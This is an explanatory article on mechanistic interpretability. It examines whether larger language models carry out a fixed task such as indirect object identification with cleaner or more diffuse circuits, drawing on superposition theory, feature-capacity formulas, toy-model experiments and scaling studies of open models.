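# Whether larger neural networks use cleaner or more diffuse circuits for the same task

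## Circuits, superposition and what counts as clean

A neural network is a program made of many simple numerical units, and training, rather than a programmer, sets the strength of the connections between them. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of one. Developers train language models in many sizes, and a large one has far more units than a simple task can need. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out which units compute what, have not settled how the computation for such a task changes as models grow. Training might dedicate a small group of the spare units to the task, or it might spread the task across a great many units that each do a little of the work and also do other things.

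In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) calls the second outcome the field's standard assumption and says researchers have rarely tested it under controlled conditions. The question is hard to settle partly because "cleaner" has several meanings, and a larger model can be cleaner in one sense and messier in another.

### One sentence inside a transformer

In indirect object identification, a model has to complete a sentence such as "After Mary and John went to the store, John gave a mango to" with "Mary". Researchers usually measure performance by the logit difference, which is the score the model assigns to "Mary" minus the score it assigns to "John".

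Nearly all current language models are transformers, which turn each token into a long list of numbers and update that list layer by layer. This list is called the residual stream, and its length is the model's width. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, describe the stream as a shared channel. Every unit takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, so a unit in the second layer can affect one in the eleventh without going through the layers in between. The channel is heavily used because it links hundreds of attention heads and, according to *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), orders of magnitude more neurons.

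An attention head moves information from one position in the text to another. At the final "to" in the mango sentence, a head can bring in the name "Mary" from the start of the sentence. A neuron is one hidden unit of a feed-forward layer (also called an MLP layer), and it works on one position at a time. It takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and applies an activation function to the result. The simplest of these, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero.

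Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced the Mary-and-John task through GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. Across 100,000 test sentences, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the other name 99.3% of the time. In effect, it lists the names, removes the one that occurs twice and outputs the one that remains. One group of heads marks the second "John" as a repeat. A second group moves this information to the end of the sentence, where it steers a third group away from "John". The third group then copies the remaining name into the output. Including helper and backup heads, the circuit they described has 26 heads.

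Those 26 heads are a circuit, a subset of a model's units and connections that reproduces most of its performance on one task. The idea comes from work on image networks, where *Zoom In* described a car detector built from detectors for wheels and windows. Researchers find circuits mainly by ablation: they remove a unit, or replace its activity, and measure how much performance drops. To check a whole circuit, they ablate everything outside it.

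The result of an ablation depends on what replaces a unit's output and on whether other units compensate. Wang and colleagues found that setting a head's output to zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later units depend on its usual average. They therefore replaced each output with its average over sentences that had the same grammar but three unrelated names. This keeps information about where names appear while removing information about which names they are. They also found backup heads that began to copy the right name only after the regular copying heads were ablated, so a head can look dispensable under ablation even if the intact model uses it for the task.

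The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) reports that a transformer with one layer and two heads perfectly solves a simplified version of this task. In that version, bare symbols replace the English, so the model sees little more than "John Mary Mary" and must answer "John". GPT-2 small has 144 heads. The comparison is rough, because GPT-2 small must also process the rest of the sentence and English grammar, but it suggests that choosing the right name requires only a small part of the model's capacity.

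### Superposition and polysemantic neurons

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "this text is French" or "this name has occurred before". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) starts from the view that a network represents a feature as a direction. The activity of a two-neuron layer is a point on a plane, and how far that point lies along a feature's direction gives the feature's strength. A plane has room for only two directions at right angles. In superposition, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, so feature directions overlap.

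Five features can be represented as arrows on a plane, running from the centre of a regular pentagon to its corners. Suppose one arrow stands for "fruit". When the input contains a fruit and none of the other four features, the reading along the fruit arrow is 1. The readings along the two neighbouring arrows, 72 degrees away, are 0.31 instead of zero, and those along the two far arrows are −0.81. These false readings are called interference. A ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, and a small negative offset removes the 0.31 readings but slightly reduces the true one. If the fruit occurs together with a feature whose arrow is 144 degrees away, both true features read only 0.19, and the absent feature between them reads 0.62. The arrangement therefore works well only if features are sparse, meaning each is rare enough that two seldom occur together.

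Feature capacity puts a number on the crowding. It is the fraction of a dimension that a feature has to itself, from 0 to 1, and in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) the total over all features cannot exceed the number of dimensions. If $w_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, its capacity is

$$C_i = \frac{\lVert w_i\rVert^4}{\sum_j (w_i\cdot w_j)^2}$$

where the sum runs over all features, including $i$ itself. For each arrow of the pentagon this gives 0.4, and five times 0.4 uses up the two dimensions exactly.

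Someone who looked at the two neurons one at a time, without knowing about the arrows, would see each respond to several unrelated things. Such neurons are polysemantic, while a monosemantic neuron responds to one feature. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that fires for pictures of both cats and cars. Researchers who tested whether such a neuron was detecting a shared property found that only cats and cars activated it. The explainer *What are polysemantic neurons?* discusses "sleekness" as a possible shared property, but a neuron that detected sleekness should also respond to snakes and ferrets.

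Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, because rotating the feature directions can produce them without it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), shows this with two features and two neurons. At first each feature lies along its own neuron, so both neurons are monosemantic. After both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, the first neuron carries the difference of the two features divided by √2, and the second carries their sum divided by √2. With feature strengths of 3 and 1, the neurons' activities are about 1.41 and 2.83. Each neuron now responds to both features, but the original strengths can still be recovered exactly. Adding the two activities and dividing by √2 gives 3, and subtracting the first from the second and dividing by √2 gives 1. The feature directions are still at right angles, so each feature has a capacity of 1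 and the features do not interfere.

Only some parts of a network discourage such a rotation. Elhage and colleagues point out that an activation function acts on each neuron separately, which encourages features to line up with neurons. The residual stream has no comparable pressure on its entries. If the stream is rotated and the weights around it are changed to match, the model behaves as before, so it makes no sense to ask what a single entry means. Even among neurons, polysemanticity can have other causes. Bereska and Gavves mention redundancy caused by noise during training, for instance by dropout, which switches units off at random. Shi and colleagues review models in which polysemantic neurons formed even though the layer had a dimension for every feature, because random starting weights had put several features on the same neuron. The extra room in a larger model therefore doesn't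 guarantee that its features will separate.

Elhage and colleagues left open whether superposition goes away once models are large enough, remains a constant fraction of the represented features, or increases, and four years later Shi and colleagues still list the question as open. As Elhage and colleagues understand it, according to a footnote, arbitrarily large models can still hold a large fraction of their features in superposition, but any given feature should get its own neuron at some model size, provided that features differ in importance. Both can be true because a larger network can also represent rarer features that a smaller one leaves out, and these can be in superposition while the earlier features move out of it. The mango sentence involves only a few given features, so measuring superposition across the whole model would not show whether those features are in superposition.

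### Four senses of "clean"

A mechanism can be called clean if each of its units has one meaning, or if interference is low. The rotated pair of features has no interference, but none of its units has a single meaning. Interference is the harder criterion to apply to a real model, because researchers usually don't know the feature directions and have to estimate them.

A mechanism can also be clean because the task needs few units, and it then makes a large difference whether one reports a count or a share. Induction is the copying of a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) finds three-head circuits for it in a model with 128 heads and in one with 256, so the share halves although the count is the same. Shares also depend on how the total is counted. The 26 heads of the Mary-and-John circuit are 18% of the heads in GPT-2 small, but Wang and colleagues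 report 1.1% because they count each head separately at every position in the sentence.

Finally, a mechanism can be clean in the sense that it is dedicated, meaning that its units serve this task and little else. Li and Subramani call this property specificity and test it separately, by comparing the damage to a task from ablating its own circuit with the damage from ablating other tasks' circuits. If the two are equal, the circuit consists of units that the model needs for everything, and we learn little about the task from finding it. In a diffuse mechanism, the opposite of a dedicated one, many units each contribute a small part and often serve other tasks too.

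A neuron with one meaning can serve several tasks. A neuron that responds only to repeated names is monosemantic, but a model could use it for the mango sentence, for working out whom "she" refers to and for continuing a list of guests. The following invented numbers show how a circuit can become cleaner in one sense but not in another as a model grows.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
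| Neurons in the model | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Neurons the task needs (count) | 50 | 200 |
| Share of all neurons | 5% | 2% |
| Needed neurons with a single meaning | 10 of 50 | 120 of 200 |
| Needed neurons that other tasks also use | 20 of 50 | 150 of 200 |
| Average false reading of "this name is a repeat" | 0.30 | 0.10 |

The large model is cleaner if judged by the share, the meanings or the interference. It is worse for deleting the task without harming the rest of the model, because there are four times as many neurons to deal with and three quarters of them have other uses. A finding that larger models are "cleaner" is therefore incomplete unless the sense is specified.

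### What grows, and what has to stay fixed

"Larger" is also ambiguous. A wider residual stream has more directions at right angles to each other, so it can carry more features without overlap. Extra neurons give the model more places to apply an activation function and so compute new features from old ones. A designer can add neurons without widening the stream, which might ease crowding in the neurons but not in the stream. Extra depth, meaning more layers, allows more steps in sequence. The heads that mark the repeated "John" have to come before the heads that copy "Mary", and additional layers leave room for a longer chain or for repeating the same step several times. But each layer works on what earlier layers left in the stream, and Shi and colleagues caution that adding up the widths of the layers does not give the capacity of the whole network.

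Different measures of model size do not always rise together. In Pythia, a family of open models that researchers often use to compare sizes, the 410-million-parameter model has 384 attention heads and the 1-billion-parameter model has 128, according to *Spectral Probe-Circuits*. The five models in Li and Subramani's main comparison have between 234 and 1,188 components if each head and each whole feed-forward layer counts as one, a fivefold range. The same models have between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons, which differ by a factor of only about 1.5.

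The task has to stay the same across model sizes, or a difference between circuits may only reflect a difference between tasks. In an experiment on factual recall by Venkatesh, changing the test set reversed the trend with model size. Venkatesh counted the heads whose removal destroyed 80% of a Pythia model's accuracy. When each model was tested on the facts it could complete correctly, the number fell from 36 heads in the 1.4-billion-parameter model to 4 in the 6.9-billion-parameter one, which would suggest a more concentrated circuit. But the smaller model was tested on 265 facts and the larger one on 357. On the 84 facts that all the Pythia models in the experiment could complete, the number rose from 50 to 93.

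Even small changes in wording can affect how well a circuit scores. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) describes a circuit for the Mary-and-John task that was found using sentences with the names in a single order. It scored 0.87 on sentences of that kind and 0.54 when the order of the first two names changed. The models being compared must also be able to do the task, because a circuit for doing something badly is not a smaller or larger version of a circuit for doing it well. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) tests five Pythia models that span a twentyfold range of size on one task. The four larger models answer at least 92.9% of cases correctly, but the smallest answers only 30% to 67% correctly, so the study treats it as a boundary case.

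The measure of success must also be the same across models. Counting the heads that suffice to reproduce a behaviour is different from counting the heads whose removal breaks it, and backup heads can increase either count. A fixed task therefore means the same narrow task, with the same inputs and success measure, given to models of different sizes that can all perform it.

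## Why spare capacity could give a task its own neurons

A fixed task should need roughly the same features in a large model as in a small one. In a small model, those features may have to overlap with features that other tasks use, because there are too few dimensions to keep them all apart. A larger model has more dimensions, so the features could separate, each with its own direction or even its own neuron. The evidence for this argument comes mostly from toy models, which are small networks trained on artificial data. Researchers choose the features in that data, so they can measure exactly how much capacity each one gets.

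### How features compete for room

In the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, the input is a list of $n$ numbers, one for each feature. Each number is zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze the list into $m$ numbers, where $m$ is smaller than $n$, and then rebuild it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

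Column $i$ of the matrix $W$ is the direction $w_i$ of feature $i$, and $b$ holds one offset for each output. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to lower the loss, which is the squared error on each feature weighted by the feature's importance $I_i$:

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

A feature is important if errors on it greatly reduce the network's performance. For an image classifier that tells dog breeds apart, a floppy-ear detector might be one of the most important features.

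Representing one more feature lowers the loss because the network can then reconstruct that feature's value, but it also raises the loss if the feature's direction overlaps with others and causes interference. Without the ReLU, once all $m$ dimensions are in use, interference always raises the loss by more than the extra feature lowers it, so the network represents only the $m$ most important features and drops the rest. With the ReLU, some overlaps add almost no loss as long as the features rarely occur together.

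A network with two features and one dimension illustrates the trade-off. The network can use the whole dimension for feature 1 and always output the average value for feature 2. It can also share the dimension by pointing the features in opposite directions, so that positive values of $h$ represent feature 1 and negative values represent feature 2. Sharing reproduces the features exactly when at most one is present, but they partly cancel when both are. Suppose the features are equally important and each is present with probability $p = 1 - S$. The expected loss is then $p/3 - p^2/4$ if only feature 1 uses the dimension and $p^2/3$ if they share it. For $p = 0.1$, sharing reduces the loss by a factor of about nine (0.003 against 0.031). If both features are always present, sharing quadruples the loss (0.333 against 0.083).

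If the two features are equally important, sharing a dimension lowers the loss whenever $p$ is below about 0.57. If feature 2 is only a tenth as important, sharing lowers the loss only when $p$ is below 0.16, because it causes errors on an important feature to represent a less important one. The network in this example shares only because it lacks a second dimension. With two dimensions, it can place the features at right angles, and the loss falls to zero for every value of $p$.

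Larger versions of the toy model behave similarly. With five features in two dimensions, the network represents only the two most important features when features are dense. At 80% sparsity it represents four features as two opposite pairs, and at 90% it represents all five as the pentagon described earlier. In networks with 20 features and five dimensions, rising sparsity puts less important features into superposition first and the most important ones last. Widening a network would probably do the reverse, taking the most important features out of superposition first.

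Features that occur together are a special case. Elhage and colleagues trained a ten-dimensional network on two groups of ten features, where the features in a group were always present or absent together. The network placed the features within each group nearly at right angles, so the overlaps were between the groups. If language models do the same, the features of one task could interfere very little with each other while sharing all their dimensions with another task's features. The mechanism would then look clean on the task's own inputs even though it wasn't dedicated to that task.

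### From a dimension to a neuron

As the rotated pair of features showed, a feature can have its own dimension without having its own neuron. To study neurons, Elhage and colleagues put a ReLU on the hidden layer and trained the network to output the absolute value of each input feature, which now ranged from −1 to 1. This calculation needs the hidden ReLU, and two neurons can do it for one feature, since $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. With three features and six neurons, the network learned this solution, with one neuron for each feature's positive values and another for its negative values.

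They then trained networks with 100 features and 40 neurons, which is enough for only 20 features if no two features share a neuron. The importance of feature $i$ was $0.8^i$, so the twentieth feature was about 1.4% as important as the first. The result depended on how often the features were present.

| Probability that a feature is present | Neurons after training |
|---|---|
| 1.0 and 0.3 | All monosemantic |
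| 0.1 | A few slightly polysemantic |
| 0.03 | A small number highly polysemantic, representing features of low importance |
| 0.01 | More polysemantic neurons, but many still monosemantic |
| 0.001 | All highly polysemantic |

In the middle of this range, the neurons for the most important features tended to be monosemantic, while less important features shared neurons. This pattern fits the argument from spare capacity, but the support is only indirect, because the experiment varied sparsity and kept the number of neurons at 40. The last row is also a reason for caution about the argument, as even the most important features shared neurons when features were rare enough.

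The prediction is also partly true by definition. Elhage and colleagues define a feature, for working purposes, as a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and they admit that this is slightly circular. By this definition, every feature gets its own neuron in a large enough network, but we still have to find out which properties are features. Perhaps "this name has occurred before" is not one of them, and no model of any size has a neuron for it.

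### How a network divides its capacity

*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* gives a rule for how much room each feature should get. The rule uses the capacity formula given earlier. Take three equally important features in two dimensions, with directions of length 1 that are 120 degrees apart. The dot product of any two different directions is −1/2, so each feature has a capacity of

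$$C_i = \frac{1}{1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac14} = \frac23$$

and the three together use up both dimensions. If two of the features occur together at full strength, each of them reads 0.5 instead of 1. A third dimension lets all three directions stand at right angles. The dot products between different features are then zero, each capacity is 1, and two features that occur together both read 1.

When features differ in importance, the rule divides a fixed total capacity among them. At the optimum, every feature that has a fraction of a dimension would lower the loss by the same amount, $\lambda$, per unit of added capacity. Otherwise the network could lower the loss by moving capacity from one of these features to another. A feature gets no capacity if its gain is below $\lambda$ even at zero capacity, and it gets a whole dimension if its gain is still above $\lambda$ at a capacity of 1. Fractions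 occur only when returns diminish, so that each added bit of capacity lowers the loss by less than the one before. In the study's toy models, returns diminish when features are sparse and increase when they are dense, so in the dense case every feature has a capacity of either 0 or 1.

For a network that squares its activations instead of applying a ReLU, the allocation has an exact solution. If $v_i$ is the importance of feature $i$ and $k$ is the kurtosis, a statistic that is high for sparse features, then

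$$C_i = \frac{k-1}{k-3}\cdot\frac{v_i}{\lambda} - \frac{2}{k-3}$$

with anything below 0 raised to 0 and anything above 1 lowered to 1. The value of $\lambda$ is whatever makes the capacities add up to the number of dimensions. The table below applies the formula to four features with importances of 8, 4, 2 and 1 and a kurtosis of 13. A feature has that kurtosis if it is zero in 12 cases out of 13 and otherwise takes a value of fixed size, equally often positive and negative.

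| Dimensions | Importance 8 | Importance 4 | Importance 2 | Importance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The feature with importance 4 starts with a quarter of a dimension and gets a full dimension to itself once there are three dimensions. Its importance stays the same, so it gains only because there is more room. If a task depends on a few important features, a larger model could come to represent them without interference in the same way, even while other features still share dimensions.

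### Which tasks get the room

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, apply similar reasoning to whole tasks. In their theoretical model, a network learns many tasks at once through a shared layer of $N$ units. Task $k$ makes up a fraction $\pi_k$ of the training data and depends on several features, where feature $j$ has strength $\lambda_{k,j}$ (unrelated to the $\lambda$ above). The best network of width $N$ keeps the $N$ features with the highest utility, which is frequency times strength:

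$$u_{k,j} = \pi_k\,\lambda_{k,j}$$

Suppose that one task makes up 90% of the data and another 10%, and that each has features of strength 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The common task's features have utilities of 0.9, 0.45, 0.225, 0.113 and 0.056. The rare task's strongest feature has a utility of 0.1, so it ranks fifth overall. A network of width 4 uses all its capacity for the common task, although it could learn the rare task if it trained on nothing else. At width 5, the rare task's critical width, the network also learns the rare task's strongest feature, which ranks above the common task's fifth. A complex task, whose strength is spread over many features, needs a wider network for the same reason.

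Width also helps during training. In gradient descent, a network changes its weights slightly after each batch of examples to lower the loss on that batch. Updates for common tasks can undo what the network has just learned about a rare one. Huang and colleagues prove that this interference is limited, because the common tasks change the shared layer only to the extent that it has not yet captured their features. A wide network soon captures most of those features, so the common tasks' updates become weak, while in a narrow network they stay strong. In the simplest example, two tasks compete for one neuron, and the neuron's alignment with the rare task shrinks by a factor of about $e^{-2\eta G}$ over $G$ updates for the common task, where $\eta$ is the size of each step. With $\eta = 0.01$, about 14% of the alignment is left after 100 updates.

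To test this, they withheld a rare task for up to 1,280 steps at a time, then supplied all the missing examples in a single batch so that the task's overall frequency stayed the same. Narrow networks learned some of the task from each such batch but lost almost all of it before the next. Wide networks retained enough to improve from one such batch to the next.

Huang and colleagues then trained language models from the open OLMo family, with 4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters, on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. From the smallest model to the largest, the residual stream widened from 64 to 4,096 dimensions and each feed-forward layer from 512 to 32,768 neurons. They inserted examples of two artificial tasks into the text. In one, 100 arbitrary tokens have a hidden order, and the model must tell whether the first of two tokens comes before the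 second in that order. In the other, each token stands for a number from 0 to 99, and the model must add two of them and give the remainder after division by 100. The frequency of the examples ranged from roughly 1,000 per batch to one every ten batches. Larger models learned the tasks at lower frequencies. Only the larger models went on to solve additions that were not in their training data, and only at the higher frequencies.

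For the ordering task, the researchers also measured how much updates from ordinary text interfered with the task. In the first-layer neurons with the largest gradients on the task, they compared the direction of these updates with the direction that would improve the task. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. In the 20-million-parameter model, the similarity was 0.10 ± 0.09, so ordinary text kept moving the weights at random along the task's direction. In the 1-billion-parameter model, it was 0.00008 ± 0.02. When a batch contained task examples, the combined update had a similarity of 0.04 with the task's direction in the 300-million-parameter model and 0.08 in the 1-billion-parameter model.

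This is good evidence that larger models learn tasks that smaller ones miss, but much weaker evidence about whether a task the small model already performs gets a cleaner mechanism. The theory is linear, and every feature of every task has a direction orthogonal to all the others, so a feature that the network keeps is free of interference at any width. Extra width goes entirely to features that the network had left out. In the OLMo runs, the researchers measured how well the models represented each task's features and how much the updates conflicted, but did not test whether the task's neurons served other purposes. A neuron could respond to some unrelated property of ordinary text even if updates for that text no longer disturb the ordering task.

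### More neurons than features

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, tested more directly whether extra neurons make a network cleaner. They fixed the number of features at 512 and varied the number of neurons. About eight features were present in each example. The network received the 512 feature values compressed into 64 numbers and had to recover the originals. They presented each feature alone, added up each neuron's responses, and called a neuron monosemantic if a single feature accounted for more than 99.9% of its total.

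Wider networks had more monosemantic neurons. The loss fell as width increased until there were more neurons than features, after which further widening mostly increased the number of monosemantic neurons. The share of neurons that were monosemantic peaked at one neuron per feature, although Jermyn and colleagues suspect that longer training would have raised it in the widest networks.

Even in networks with 1,024 neurons, twice as many as there were features, the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, affected how clean the result was. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron and five had two. At low rates, many neurons responded to a large fraction of all the features, yet the loss was the same. Jermyn and colleagues could steer training towards the clean solutions by starting every neuron with a negative offset, which kept it inactive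 unless its input was strong. On a different task, computing absolute values, cleaner networks had a lower loss than diffuse ones.

The features with two neurons matter for counting units because the two neurons together separated real occurrences of the feature from false readings caused by interference better than one neuron could. If a larger language model uses its extra neurons in this way, its mechanism for a task could become more monosemantic and more accurate even as it uses more neurons.

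### Sharing a neuron by accident

In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues use the term incidental polysemanticity for features sharing a neuron because of random starting weights, which can happen even when there are plenty of neurons. Before training, each feature by chance matches one neuron slightly better than the rest. If training favours sparse activity, that match strengthens until no other neuron represents the feature. But the same neuron may start as the best match for two unrelated features, such as dogs and aeroplanes, and training can then strengthen both matches.

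If each of $n$ features lands on one of $m$ neurons at random, the expected number of pairs that land on the same neuron is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2m}$$

If 100 features are each assigned to a neuron at random, an average of about 5 of the 4,950 possible pairs will share a neuron when there are 1,000 neurons, and about 0.5 when there are 10,000. The number of neurons has to be roughly the square of the number of features to make sharing unlikely.

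An earlier report on the same work, *Incidental polysemanticity*, describes an experiment with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons, in which a penalty on activity made the neurons compete for features. When two features collide on the same neuron, they should end up sharing it about half the time. If both push the neuron in the same direction, they interfere, and the neuron stops representing at least one of them. If they push in opposite directions, positive activity can represent one feature and negative activity the other, so the neuron can keep both. The predicted number of polysemantic neurons is therefore about $n^2/4m$, where $n$ is the number of features and $m$ the number of neurons. This gives 64 in the narrowest network and 4 in the widest. The trained networks followed this formula fairly closely.

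A reader commented that the report's training data never contained two features at once. If features sometimes occurred together, a neuron shared by two of them would cause errors, and the reader expected polysemanticity to drop sharply, perhaps to zero. The reply was that unrelated features seldom occur together in practice either, though both sides agreed that the effect should be measured. The networks of Jermyn and colleagues are some evidence that neurons can still be shared when features occur together, since about eight features were present at a time and polysemantic solutions still occurred. In those networks, though, single neurons responded to most of the features instead of two.

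For a fixed set of features, these accidents become rarer as a network grows. If 100 features are assigned to neurons at random, each has about a 9% chance of sharing its neuron in a network of 1,000 neurons and a 1% chance in a network of 10,000. If the larger network also has ten times as many features, the chance returns to about 9%, and the expected number of pairs sharing a neuron is 50, compared with 5 in the smaller network.

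### How fast the competition grows

Sharing caused by a shortage of room depends on the same ratio. Suppose that in the squaring network of *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, one feature competes for $D$ dimensions with $N-1$ others that are all equally important. If the features are very sparse, it gets its own dimension only if it is about $(N-1)/(D-1)$ times as important as each of the others. With 1,000 features and 100 dimensions, that is about ten times. Doubling the dimensions lowers this to about five times, but doubling the features as well brings it back to about ten. Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern in their toy model when equally important features far outnumbered the dimensions. Doubling the dimensions doubled the number of features the network represented, so each one had as little room as before.

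The argument that a larger model will give a task its own neurons therefore assumes that capacity grows faster than the set of features competing for it. When features are very sparse, one that is a tenth as important as another takes up about a tenth as much capacity, so a model could keep adding rare and trivial features while the ones behind the Mary-and-John task separate. The assumption fails if a larger model also finds many new features that are about as useful as the old ones, or so many minor ones that their combined importance is large. Language models might then stay in strong superposition, with nearly all their features overlapping at every size, and the extra dimensions would not be spare.

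## Why a wider model may remain in superposition

Whether a wider network has dimensions to spare depends on how it handles having more features than dimensions. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) describes two extremes. In weak superposition, a network represents its most frequent features without overlap and ignores the rest. In strong superposition, it represents nearly all its features, with overlap.

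When superposition is either weak or strong, widening a network does not give a feature it already represents a dimension of its own. Suppose a network has three dimensions for six features. In weak superposition, the three most frequent features already have a dimension each, and a fourth dimension goes to the fourth most frequent feature, which the network did not previously represent. In strong superposition, a fourth dimension lets all six directions spread out a little, but six directions cannot all be at right angles in four dimensions. A feature moves from a shared dimension to its own only in intermediate cases, where some features have their own dimensions and others share.

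### How weight decay changes the amount of superposition

Liu and colleagues used almost the same toy model as Elhage and colleagues, with 1,000 features and between 10 and 100 dimensions. The frequency of feature $i$ was proportional to $1/i^\alpha$, so a larger $\alpha$ made the frequencies more unequal. Each example contained one feature on average.

To control the amount of superposition, they varied weight decay, a common training technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If $w_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $\eta$ the step size and $\gamma$ the strength of the decay, each step also applies

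$$w_i \leftarrow (1-\eta\gamma)\,w_i$$

A feature then keeps its direction only if learning lengthens $w_i$ as fast as decay shortens it. The network has few chances to learn a rare feature, so strong decay removes it. For negative $\gamma$, the researchers used a different rule that pulls the length of every $w_i$ towards 1, which keeps rare features in the network. They counted a feature as represented if the length of its $w_i$ was above 1/2. The networks represented about as many features as they had dimensions when decay was strong, and nearly all the features when it was weak or negative.

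In weak superposition, the loss comes from the features the model ignores, so it depends on their total frequency. In strong superposition, the loss comes from interference and falls roughly as $1/m$, where $m$ is the width, if the feature frequencies are not too unequal. When features were sparse, strong superposition gave a much lower loss than weak superposition.

The $1/m$ comes from geometry. The squares of the $m$ entries of a vector of length 1 add up to 1. If the vector points in a random direction, no entry is special, so each square averages $1/m$. The overlap with another direction is the entry along that direction, so the squared overlap of two random directions also averages $1/m$. Careful arrangement can improve on this only slightly if features far outnumber dimensions. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, give a standard proof that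 the average squared overlap of $n$ directions in $m$ dimensions is at least

$$\frac{n-m}{m(n-1)}$$

For three directions in a plane this is 1/4, which spacing them 120 degrees apart achieves. For 50,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions it is 0.00098, while random directions average 0.001.

The bound is a theorem, but Liu and colleagues say they did not rigorously solve the toy model they use to link overlaps to loss. They assumed that trained directions spread out evenly and checked the result by experiment. This assumption failed when feature frequencies were very unequal. Frequent features then overlapped much less than rare ones, and the loss fell faster than $1/m$.

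### Widths of 1,000 and 4,000

The table below applies the geometry to networks with random feature directions. The false reading is the typical error on one feature when 20 others are present at strength 1, assuming that their contributions are equally likely to be positive or negative, and so partly cancel.

| | Width 1,000, 50,000 features | Width 4,000, 50,000 features | Width 4,000, 200,000 features |
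|---|---|---|---|
| Average squared overlap | 0.001 | 0.00025 | 0.00025 |
| Typical overlap | 0.032 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| Typical false reading | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Feature capacity | 0.020 | 0.074 | 0.020 |

If the wider network represents four times as many features, each feature still has only 2% of a dimension, but the typical false reading halves. This is because the error depends on the width and on how many features are present at once, while capacity depends on how many features the network represents in total. A larger model could therefore perform the Mary-and-John task with less interference even if none of the task's features gained its own dimension or neuron, and the model's neurons were just as polysemantic as before.

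The improvement requires the number of features present at once to stay about the same. If the wider network also detected four times as many features in each input, 80 others would be present instead of 20, and the false reading would return to 0.14.

### Evidence from open language models

Liu and colleagues tested whether language models are in strong superposition, using four open families, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature. The output layer has one direction per token, and the model scores each token by how far the final residual stream points along its direction. The average squared overlap between these directions was roughly $1/m$ across the models.

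They also fitted the models' losses on several datasets with

$$L = \frac{C}{m^{\alpha_m}} + L_0$$

where $L_0$ is the part of the loss that does not depend on model size. The exponent $\alpha_m$ came out at 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted value of 1. At 0.91, going from a width of 1,000 to 4,000 divides the width-dependent part of the loss by about 3.5. Weak superposition would predict a much smaller gain. Token frequencies are roughly proportional to 1/rank, so with 50,000 tokens the total frequency of the ignored ones would fall by a factor of only about 1.5.

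The match is suggestive, but other mechanisms could produce it. Wider models in these families are usually deeper, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that depth may account for part of the fitted exponent. They also cite a rival theory that derives a $1/m$ law from many parameters doing the same job with independent noise, although they consider it less relevant to language models.

The overlaps are weaker evidence than they may seem. To represent all 50,000 tokens in a few thousand dimensions, a model has to let their directions overlap. Random directions also give $1/m$, so that result doesn't show that training found an efficient arrangement. As Shi and colleagues note, the analysis covers only the output layer, whereas a feature such as "this name has occurred before" belongs to the intermediate layers.

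Borobia and colleagues also studied those layers, analysing 40 released matrices of directions. Of these, 24 came from sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to break a model's activity down into many features. With the best possible linear readout, interference in all 40 was about 0.5% to 20% higher than for the same number of random directions. The excess arises because features get unequal amounts of room. It almost disappeared when the researchers fitted autoencoders to an untrained copy of the same model, so it seems to reflect what the model learned. Real models may therefore favour some features over others even though nearly all features overlap, but we can't tell from the study whether the favoured features are the ones that familiar tasks use.

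### When extra width adds features and when it eases crowding

Width can also determine how many features a network represents. In *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained toy models with 10,000 equally frequent features, of which 50 were present on average. Narrow networks represented only some of the features, and the vectors of the others shrank almost to nothing, although all the features were equally useful. Wider networks represented more features, until at a critical width they represented all 10,000. At every width tested, the networks represented more features than they had dimensions.

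Representing a feature causes interference, which falls with width. Ignoring it causes an error that does not depend on width. If $E$ of $n$ features are present on average, the two costs are comparable at a critical width of about

$$m^* \sim E \log\frac{n}{E}$$

up to a constant factor. With 10,000 features and 50 present, the expression gives about 265. Guo and colleagues derived it from an approximation that treats interference as random noise, and trained networks agreed well with it.

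This limits the earlier result, because the loss falls as $1/m$ only above the critical width. Below it, the loss depends only weakly on width, and extra dimensions go largely to features that the network had ignored. The number of represented features per dimension peaked around the critical width, so widening a network that is below it can leave the features it already represents with less space on average. Above the critical width, the network already represents every feature, so extra dimensions reduce the number of features per dimension. Each feature can have its own dimension only once there are as many dimensions as features.

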